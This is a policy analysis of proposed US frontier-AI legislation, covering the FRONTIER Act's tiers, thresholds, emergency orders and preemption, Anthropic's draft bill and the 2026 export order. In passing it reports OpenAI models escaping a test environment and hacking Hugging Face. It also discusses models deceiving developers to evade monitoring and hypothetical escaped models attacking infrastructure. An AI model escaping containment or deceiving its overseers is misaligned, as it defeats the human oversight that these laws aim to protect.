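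In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill's July 23 referral to two House committees as the latest action. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### Three tiers of developer

The bill sorts developers by compute first, then by revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below it.

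| Tier | Test | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; register with the government; report regularly on risks from internal use |
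| Very large | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, said that tying coverage to spending lets smaller innovators avoid red tape (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The spending test also selects different companies than California's revenue test does. A developer that earns $600 million a year but has spent only $900 million on AI in three years has the full set of duties in California but would be in the lowest federal tier. A startup that has earned $60 million and spent $2 billion would be a large developer under the federal bill but not in California.

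The two upper tiers require both revenue and spending. A laboratory that had raised and spent $12 billion without selling anything would stay in the lowest tier, where it would need neither a framework nor an audit. The June draft was more lenient, because it exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less from every frontier duty.

As in Illinois, auditors check each year whether large developers followed their own frameworks. But the bill also directs a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set minimum requirements for those frameworks. That official could probably reject a very lenient capability threshold, which nobody can do under California's SB 53.

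### Reports that don't depend on casualties

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's and keeps the figure of more than 50 people. It is broader, however, because SB 53 refers to "expert-level" help with a CBRN weapon, while the bill refers to any help that isn't publicly available and adds cyber weapons to the list. If a hacker used a model's help to build software that shut down a hospital network and killed 120 patients, the deaths would probably count under the bill even though a human directed every step. But the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon".

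The sponsors also restored the requirement that the harm come from a single incident, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted was missing from their draft. Twenty separate chemical attacks that killed ten people each would have exceeded the draft's threshold but probably wouldn't exceed the bill's.

The 50-person figure matters for some duties and not for others.

| Event or duty | Does the 50-person figure apply? |
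|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights | No; the developer must report it |
| A developer loses control of a model | No; the developer must report it |
| A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring | Indirectly; the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| Frameworks, audits and assessments | Yes, through the definition of catastrophic risk |
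| Emergency orders | Yes, through the same definition |

Under SB 53, a theft of weights or a loss of control counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. The federal bill would require a report even if nobody was hurt. A foreign intelligence service that copied a model's weights would trigger the duty, and so would an employee who opened them without permission and copied nothing. Reports of cases like the employee's could become a nuisance, but officials can ignore a trivial report more easily than they can discover an unreported theft.

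The bill does not define "loss of control". OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, but hurt nobody. The incident looks like a loss of control, yet a developer could argue that it had quickly regained control of the models or that they were only doing the task they were given in the test. After the incident, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, wanted to add language on containment to the bill, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

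An incident report would need to contain little more than the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, unless the Under Secretary required more by regulation. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order a new assessment of a very large developer but would have no similar power over smaller developers, so officials would have to rely on what those companies chose to tell them.

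### Benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk

The organisations that assess very large developers would apply a standard called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Neither the state laws nor the EU's Code of Practice contains such an explicit trade-off.

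An assessor would have to estimate how much good the model will do, how likely it is to contribute to a catastrophe with its safeguards in place, and how bad the catastrophe would be. The assessor would also need a way to compare deaths with money. For example, a model with expected benefits of $5 billion a year might also help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. At the Department of Transportation's value of about $13 million per prevented death, those deaths would count as a loss of $13 trillion.

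- If the yearly chance of the epidemic is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $1.3 billion, and the model passes.
- If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $13 billion, and the model fails.

Nobody can yet measure the probability of such an attack well enough to tell these cases apart. The benefits are hard to estimate too, especially for a model that a company uses only to speed up its own research. The bill doesn't specify whose benefits count, or whether the baseline for comparison is no AI or a competitor's model that already does most of the same work.

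Even with perfect estimates, the standard would allow a model with $20 billion in benefits to carry a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing a million people. That is five times the frequency that HSE considers intolerable for an industrial accident that kills 50. Unlike HSE's criterion, which limits the risk however profitable the plant is, the bill allows more risk from a more useful model.

The bill's standard can excuse a developer from taking a cheap precaution. In this example, a $100 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $6.5 billion in expected harm. A court applying negligence law would probably expect the developer to adopt it, but the model passes under the bill's definition without it, because $20 billion is more than $13 billion.

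The comparison is also uneven, because it counts all of a model's anticipated benefits but only the harm that meets the definition of catastrophic risk. An assessor who applied the definition literally would ignore a series of attacks that killed ten people each.

The best argument for the standard is that it makes assessors consider likelihood, which capability thresholds mostly ignore. It also prevents an unlikely danger from automatically outweighing a large medical or economic benefit. A better version would keep the comparison but add a maximum acceptable risk and a duty to adopt safeguards that cost less than the harm they prevent.

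The assessors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, would propose their own tests and methods when they apply for a licence, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part of that plan adequate. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequate, unless it had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. It would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so victims' families could sue it only for wilful misconduct. Without that protection, few organisations would accept the work, since one missed danger could bankrupt them. But the developer chooses and hires its assessor, and assessors' strictness would have to depend mainly on the threat of losing their licence.

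A developer could keep selling a model that failed its assessment unless Commerce regulations required corrective action, which they might in some circumstances. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the assessment. It would also have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about the problems, and the assessor would then have a week to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill sets penalties for obstructing an assessment or missing a report, but none for failing to reach an acceptable level of mitigation.

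### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 of the bill provides a way to stop a model. If an assessor finds that a very large developer's model falls short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the assessor must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral, and against a frontier developer of any size.

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that developing, releasing or internally using the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts for up to 45 days.
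2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for one. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days, and has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. **Final order.** The Secretary must make a written finding that includes the facts behind it. If the department has published relevant methods for assessing such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that uses them. A final order lasts 90 days.
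4. **Renewal or withdrawal.** The Secretary can renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but needs a new finding based on current facts. If the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary must withdraw the order.

If a developer asked for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, the Secretary would have only five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. Without a renewal, the two orders together could last at most 135 days.

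An order can be narrower than a complete ban, for instance by letting hospitals and universities keep using a model while blocking anonymous accounts. By default, it also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and any model later trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer couldn't evade the order by distilling the banned model into a smaller one. It would do little about weights the public had already downloaded, because it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them.

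A company that broke an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so if the order covered its main product, it might make more money by continuing to sell the product and paying the fine. Executives would worry more about the criminal penalty for wilful violations, which is up to ten years in prison.

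The weakest part of Section 8 is its definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition covers a model that creates a foreseeable and material chance of an epidemic at any time in the next ten years, because the risk is "present" today even if no attack is imminent. The power to ban a model would then have the same legal threshold as the duty to write about it in a safety framework. A court might read more urgency into the words "imminent" and "emergency", but the bill sets no probability or time limit for the court to apply.

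The procedure partly makes up for this. The Secretary has to give reasons, prove the case at a hearing and justify the order again every 90 days. But the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, also conducts the hearing. Courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaces it, and they can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need that official's agreement.

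The bill gives the decision to one cabinet secretary, who could act quickly in a real emergency but could also use a vague threshold against a company the administration disliked, or ignore a warning about one it favoured. The Secretary must send each order to Congress within three days, which is a check on acting too readily, but the bill has no equivalent check on failing to act.

Section 8 would also be the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit on other powers applies only to frontier models. If a dangerous model had used 8 × 10^25 operations, the Secretary couldn't issue an emergency order against it, but the president could still try to use another law. That model's developer might therefore have weaker procedural protections than the developer of a frontier model.

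### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary would have to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, and could raise them by regulation but not lower them. Under the bill, the official must choose levels that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude others, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". These requirements can call for higher or lower thresholds, as the table shows for a first review two years after the bill becomes law.

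| Finding at the review | Change it supports | Could the official make it? |
|---|---|---|
| If efficiency improves sixfold a year, abilities that took 10^26 operations now take 2.8 × 10^24 | Lower the compute threshold | No |
| Computing is cheaper, so more developers of harmless models exceed 10^26 operations | Raise the compute threshold | Yes |
| Inflation has reduced the real value of $1 billion | Raise the spending threshold | Yes |
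| A laboratory with $40 million in revenue has a model that helps with weapons | Lower the revenue threshold | No |

The first row is the most serious. An official could not change the threshold even with proof that models trained with 2.8 × 10^24 operations were dangerous.

Raising the compute threshold could remove Anthropic from the bill entirely, regardless of its revenue and spending. Going by Kaplan's disclosure in December, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were below 10^26 operations, so the bill would cover the company only because of its largest training runs. If the largest took 5 × 10^26, a threshold of 10^27 would exclude them all, and the Secretary would also lose the power to issue emergency orders against Anthropic's models. It isn't clear whether a later official could undo such a mistake by repealing the regulation, since that would lower the threshold,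 though only to the level Congress had set.

There are still good reasons for a one-way rule. A company below the threshold can plan without worrying that an official will suddenly subject it to audits and emergency orders. Extending those burdens to new companies is arguably a decision for elected legislators. An agency that could lower the thresholds freely might also keep extending its own reach, and fear of this could lose the bill votes. But the duties in the lowest tier are light, so lowering the compute threshold alone would mostly mean more short reports from small developers, though it would also subject them to the emergency power, which applies to every tier.

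The case against the rule depends on how quickly Congress could act instead. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in September that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development but that progress might not be quick. The bill lacks two features of the June draft that would have pushed Congress to reconsider. Under the draft, officials would have recommended updates every year to broaden or narrow the main definitions, and the transparency rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

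Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, took another approach in S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. The department could propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. This allows the threshold to move down as well as up and keeps elected legislators responsible for it, but even a technical correction could wait for years while Congress dealt with unrelated business.

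Letting an agency raise or lower the threshold would be faster, but it could still take more than a year. The Institute for Law & AI's paper on defining "frontier model" covers the legal obstacles. US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and respond to them before they can change a definition, which often takes a year or more. The FRONTIER Act would add at least 180 days before a new threshold took effect. If the whole process took 18 months and efficiency improved sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 15-fold in that time (6^1.5 ≈ 14.7).

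An agency that relied on vague authority to extend an AI law to hundreds of new companies could also easily lose in court. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes. Under its "major questions" doctrine, agencies also need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. The institute therefore suggests that Congress write a broad definition into the statute and expressly authorise an agency to fill in and update the technical details. Because the FRONTIER Act expressly provides for raising the thresholds, a court would be very unlikely to find an implied power to lower them.

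Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold within limits, for example by no more than a factor of ten and only after publishing evidence that models below the current threshold could cause catastrophic harm. Companies would know the lowest possible threshold in advance, and officials could respond to at least the first year of algorithmic progress.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

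In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed depending less on compute thresholds. They argue that the law should apply to companies with certain characteristics, such as very high spending on AI research and development (for example, $1 billion a year), and regulate how those companies manage risk across their work.

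They argue in part that many dangers don't come from a single finished model. A company may use unreleased models to do its research, and a thief could steal its training methods as well as its weights. Developers also now improve models in so many ways that the size of one training run has become a weaker guide to what the company can do. A company's total spending changes less than the size of a training run when engineers move computing from one stage of development to another, and a startup can easily tell that it spends far less than $1 billion.

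The FRONTIER Act is only partly company-based. It uses a company's size to decide which developers have the heavier duties, but a company must first have trained a model above 10^26 operations, and its framework has to cover only its frontier models. A very large developer would therefore not have to address the dangers of a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. A fully company-based law would require it to, because the law would cover everything the company builds.

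A spending threshold misses small developers with dangerous models. The four-person company that fine-tunes a free model on virology data might spend $100,000, a ten-thousandth of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure. A threshold low enough to cover that company would also cover thousands of harmless businesses. Efficiency gains make the problem worse over time because they let developers with less money reproduce capabilities that once required very large budgets.

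As with SB 1047, a law that covers only the richest companies could still provide early warning, but a warning is useful only if somebody has the power to act on it. Such a law would work better with a separate rule for small developers, tied to specific dangers such as training on the genomes of human viruses. That rule could apply at any level of compute or spending and would cover few ordinary startups.

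### What states could still do

The FRONTIER Act would preempt some state regulation of AI, meaning that federal law would override it. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill targets.

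The June draft would have preempted all state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The bill's preemption is narrower but has no end date. Both are much milder than the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

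Scott Peters, a California Democrat and cosponsor, said the bill would replace a "fifty-state patchwork" with uniform standards. The three existing state laws share most of their wording, so they differ little for now, but the differences could grow as other states legislate. The bill would also benefit developers by letting them file one incident report instead of several. State attorneys general would keep a role, since they could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the rules.

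Large developers would have up to a year after the bill became law to publish a federal framework, but nothing in the text delays the preemption. California might therefore be unable to enforce its own framework rules for up to a year before the federal ones began, and a company could argue that it was free to drop its published commitments in the meantime. The word "new" might exempt existing state laws from preemption, although the sponsors' summary suggests that they intend to preempt those laws too.

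States would keep their general laws, including ordinary negligence rules, and the power to regulate how people and businesses use AI. They might also keep the power to pass much stricter laws than SB 53. On a plain reading, the bill would stop California from requiring a developer to publish a safety plan. But it doesn't clearly prevent a state from reviving SB 1047's ban on releasing a dangerous model, because such a ban isn't a disclosure rule, an audit or an incident report. A court might still strike down the ban for conflicting with the federal system.

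It is also unclear whether states could regulate the small virology company. The preemption clause applies to anyone who builds an AI model, which seems to include the company. However, the areas it closes to states mostly concern "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a risk from a *frontier* model. On that reading, states could still regulate models below 10^26 operations, and they could regulate more models each time the Under Secretary raised the threshold. On the broader reading, a state could not require the company to disclose or report anything about the danger, and the federal bill would not require it either.

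## Who may stop a model: the June 2026 export order and Anthropic's draft bill

The US government has forced two frontier models off the market without specifying an amount of harm. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and neither was available again until July 1. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, officials could block a model only if they convinced a judge that it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

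### Nineteen days offline

In April, Anthropic announced that an early version of Mythos was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, a skill that is also useful to hackers. President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions*, Conner's (2026) analysis for the legal site Lawfare. The order also disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

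The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic ten days later. Export controls let the department restrict which foreigners may receive a technology. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the result a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. AI companies often don't know their users' nationality, which may be why Anthropic took the models offline for everyone.

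The trade publication PYMNTS gave the reason as "potential security concerns". The administration doesn't seem to have published which ability worried it, how anyone had measured this, or what had changed by July 1. So outsiders can't tell whether officials feared 60 deaths, a billion dollars in damage or the theft of military secrets.

OpenAI then limited its June 26 release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based".

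### Licensing in practice

In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that this amounts to licensing, although no single step created a licence. After Commerce showed it could remove a company's best models from sale, a request to delay a release was hard to refuse, and OpenAI then waited for permission.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. Conner's October analysis lists the questions this leaves unanswered, including which models the framework covers, who has a copy, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The group Protect Democracy is suing to enforce its request for information (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In early November, The Information reported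 that the administration was still refusing to release details.

Discretion has some advantages. Describing exactly which hacking skill alarmed officials could help attackers, and an agency can't spend a year writing a rule while a dangerous model is on sale. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

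But a developer that doesn't know the test can't tell what to fix, and outsiders can't distinguish a security decision from a grudge. The second worry is plausible because the Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and the administration has been defending its attempt to designate the company a "supply chain risk". *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticised the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. Conner wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

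### From Anthropic's June framework to its October draft

Anthropic had voluntarily asked for the government to have the power to block AI models. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a model's release "should be blocked or reversed" if the model didn't meet high safety standards, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. The company's accompanying proposal, summarised in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government block or deter the release of models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The proposal would base fines on a company's worldwide revenue and raise them for repeated violations.

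The June framework applies to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in US state laws, if their developers earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A laboratory that spends enough would therefore be covered even if it had no sales. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* predicted that the rules would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

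Anthropic's October draft bill defines the harm more specifically and puts much tighter limits on the power to stop a model. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

| | Export order, June | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
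|---|---|---|---|
| Risk required | Not published | "Significant risk of catastrophic harm" | Foreseeable and imminent risk above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold |
| Dangers covered | Not published | Biology, hacking, loss of control, automated AI research | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, a model evading its developer's controls |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | The government, with safeguards against misuse | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |

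Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) quotes the draft's definition of catastrophic risk, which follows SB 53 almost word for word, including the single-incident rule. To block a model, officials would also have to show that the threat was imminent and that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

Politico's list of the dangers that could justify a block is shorter than SB 53's, and includes biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. If that list is complete, a model that gave expert help with a nerve agent could be a catastrophic risk under California law, but the federal government couldn't use the draft bill to block it.

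The process would begin with independent evaluators, who would register with Commerce and could take payment from the developer as long as the payment didn't depend on their findings. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment, so one that found the danger on day 10 of a 60-day assessment would have until day 63. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the 72 hours run from when the evaluator determines that the risk exists.

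Commerce would then have to present its case to the federal district court in Washington, TechSpot reported. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

### What the 50-person figure would decide

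The threshold only sets how large a risk must be before the government can use this particular power. Some coverage misread it, with TechSpot joking that killing 49 people and causing $999 million in damage apparently "isn't really a problem". A developer whose carelessness let its model contribute to 49 deaths could still face negligence claims, and prosecutors could still charge whoever used the model to kill. Similarly, a bank with $249 billion in assets avoids the Federal Reserve's strictest supervision but must still follow banking law.

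A judge would also normally have to decide before an attack, using a forecast rather than the body count on which the joke depends. Nobody could predict a toll of 49 rather than 51. If experts thought an attack would kill between 5 and 5,000 people, the government could reasonably argue that the risk exceeded the threshold.

The draft still leaves a gap below the figure. Suppose a model that manages hospital computers occasionally shuts down equipment in a way that could kill 20 patients at once. Their families could sue afterwards. But according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would bar any other federal agency from suspending a model, so federal officials might have no way to withdraw this one in advance.

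The draft might leave state courts with more power over smaller dangers than over larger ones, which the drafters probably didn't intend. Hashim reports that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. If "catastrophic risk" has its defined meaning there, a state court could perhaps suspend the hospital model because it endangers 20 people, but not a model that endangers 2,000.

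### What "imminent" adds

"Imminent" has several meanings in US law. In self-defence cases, it usually means that an attacker is about to strike. Workplace safety law lets a court act if a danger could kill someone immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. In toxic waste cases, courts have treated a danger as imminent if the threat exists now, even if nobody will fall ill for years.

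Suppose a new model can guide a biology graduate through making a virus that would kill 100,000 people, and a determined user can get past its safeguards in an afternoon. Nobody knows of anyone planning an attack, but experts estimate that releasing the model would create a 1-in-1,000 chance of one each year, or an expected 100 deaths a year.

The attack would kill 2,000 times as many people as the threshold requires, so the harm is clearly large enough. But the chance of an attack in any given month is about 1 in 12,000. Commerce loses if "imminent" means that somebody is about to attack. If the word means what it does in toxic waste law, Commerce probably wins, because it can argue that the ability and the weak safeguards already exist. Under that second reading, however, "imminent" adds little to "foreseeable", which is also the problem with the FRONTIER Act's definition.

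Now suppose the developer finds a user who is three weeks from finishing the virus. The threat is imminent on any reading, but the police can arrest the user and the developer can close the account. A strict judge who had refused the first petition because there was no attacker could therefore refuse this one because there are alternatives to blocking the model.

The test works better for a model that has escaped and is attacking a power grid, because that danger is immediate and may have no other remedy. Even then, an order to the developer would accomplish little if the developer had lost control of every copy.

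The judge would do better to ask when the last good chance to prevent the harm will pass. If a company is about to publish its model's weights, that chance ends on the day of release, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. The danger would then be urgent even if the first attack were likely to be years away. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can withdraw the model later, so the government could wait a little longer for better evidence.

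### A disclosure definition as a limit on power

The main objection to the draft is that it takes a definition written to make companies disclose risks and turns it into a condition the government must meet before it can act. A company that isn't sure whether a risk is "material" under SB 53 can easily add a page about it to its safety framework, but the same uncertainty would count against Commerce under the draft, because Commerce would have to prove that the risk is material. If the evidence were consistent with a yearly chance of an epidemic anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, a developer could still discuss the risk without difficulty, but Commerce might struggle to prove that it was material.

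The single-incident rule would also do more damage in the draft bill than in California's law. If twenty unconnected groups used a model to make biological weapons and each killed ten people, California's definition might leave a gap in the company's documents. Under the draft, the model could stay on sale after those 200 deaths unless Commerce could show that some later attack would exceed the threshold by itself.

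Lowering the threshold from 50 would make little difference for the largest biological attacks, though. An epidemic would exceed a threshold of 5 or 5,000 just as surely, and in the virus example Commerce would lose because of the requirement that harm be "imminent". A lower threshold would help most with smaller cyberattacks and escapes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, cites the Hugging Face break-in as the kind of example that people arguing for lower thresholds used to lack. The break-in injured nobody, so it would have met the draft's test only if it had shown that something far worse was imminent.

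Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it directs the court to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Suppose a 90-day order would cost a developer $5 billion, while the model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an epidemic that kills a million people in that time. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, or $13 billion at the Department of Transportation's value per life. A judge who weighed both harms would grant the order, but the draft explicitly lists only the harm of blocking the model. A sensible judge would consider the danger anyway, since it is the subject of the petition, but the developer's lawyers could argue that Congress had left it out on purpose.

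Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting frontier development, because it would block state action too.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected that evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence or official standards. He therefore expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Mowshowitz adds that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. A lenient evaluator could then leave Commerce with no evidence to take to court, however good the court was.

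Hashim objects to the draft as a whole because it would override the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois while giving Commerce no authority to set standards for evaluators or for a safe model. Any later tightening would need a new act of Congress. He thinks the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's, but he judges the draft much weaker overall. He sees it as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after a capricious administration targeted the company.

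That motive doesn't make a court hearing a bad idea. In June, Commerce stopped two models without publishing its reasons, and a judge who owed the department no deference would have demanded them. But judges aren't virologists, and a court deciding every technical question afresh would have to choose between the developer's experts and the government's, when the developer would usually know far more about its own model. As a compromise, the judge could check independently that the government had real evidence and had followed a published method, while giving some weight to a qualified evaluator's scientific findings.

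Mowshowitz wants the sequence reversed, so that officials take a model down first and argue the case afterwards, with a quick route to court. A mistaken block costs money, and he thinks the one in June also permanently damaged allies' trust in American technology. But a company can put a blocked model back on sale, while an epidemic is irreversible. This argument is strong if the first order expires within days, but weaker if it can last for months.

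### Anthropic's replies

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to the critics within days that the threshold was "pulled directly from existing standards in California law". The numbers and most of the definition do come from California law, but California doesn't use them to limit a power to block models. The state's one serious attempt at a release ban, the vetoed SB 1047, would have banned release if an unreasonable risk remained, even if that risk wasn't imminent.

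Cimino's second reply was that the threshold wouldn't absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools, and that the blocking power wouldn't replace export controls or other national security powers. The liability point answers the joke about 49 deaths. The point about export controls is harder to reconcile with the clause that stops any other agency from suspending a model. In June, a restriction on foreign users effectively suspended Fable 5. If Commerce could still impose such a restriction, the draft wouldn't prevent a repeat, and the carefully limited court procedure would exist beside a power with no published threshold. If Commerce couldn't, the government would have lost a tool that Cimino said it would keep.

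He compared the court procedure to how the law already handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz answered that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be permanent. Mowshowitz also noted that in workplace cases a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer.

Cimino accepted that the standard of proof mustn't be so strict that officials could never use the power in a real emergency, and wrote that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". He promised to rewrite the preemption wording so that states clearly kept a role in areas such as standards for evaluators and a company's ability to shut down its models. He said the draft was only a translation of the June framework and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted.

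Anthropic wrote in June that Congress shouldn't override state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. By October, its draft bill had changed the framework's "significant risk" to an "imminent" one and dropped automated AI research from the dangers that could justify blocking a model. The draft's power to stop a model therefore doesn't meet Anthropic's own condition for overriding the states.

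### Amodei's November proposals

No revised draft seems to have become public by early December. On November 30, Amodei published a broader outline for legislation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026; date from Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The outline has five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators based inside the laboratories, a limit on how fast AI systems may build their own successors, and government control over the pace of frontier development. It would let the government block risky training and would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

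On state law, Amodei's essay moves a long way from the October draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wants developers to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every safety rule. That would rule out a liability shield like the one in Illinois's SB 3444, but it is milder than the Future of Life Institute's proposal, under which careful developers would also be liable. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic in October, strongly agreed with Amodei on both points.

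Others thought the outline was too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and so probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate from there. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, attacks the company's first voluntary step, which is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, it grows by about 7% in 14 days and 56% in 90. Even those figures overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model.

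The October test would hardly work for a power to block training. Before training begins, volunteers and biosecurity experts have no model to test, so Commerce couldn't show what it would enable anyone to do, let alone that more than 50 people were in imminent danger. Officials would need earlier evidence, such as the previous model's abilities, the next one's planned size, or the developer's record of containing its systems. A fixed waiting period is simpler because it needs no estimate of casualties. But someone would have to define which models are "much stronger" than the last, and that requires a measure of general capability.

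## Perplexity as a limit on general capability

On the day Amodei published his outline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a way to measure how much stronger one model is than another. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they ask frontier developers to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

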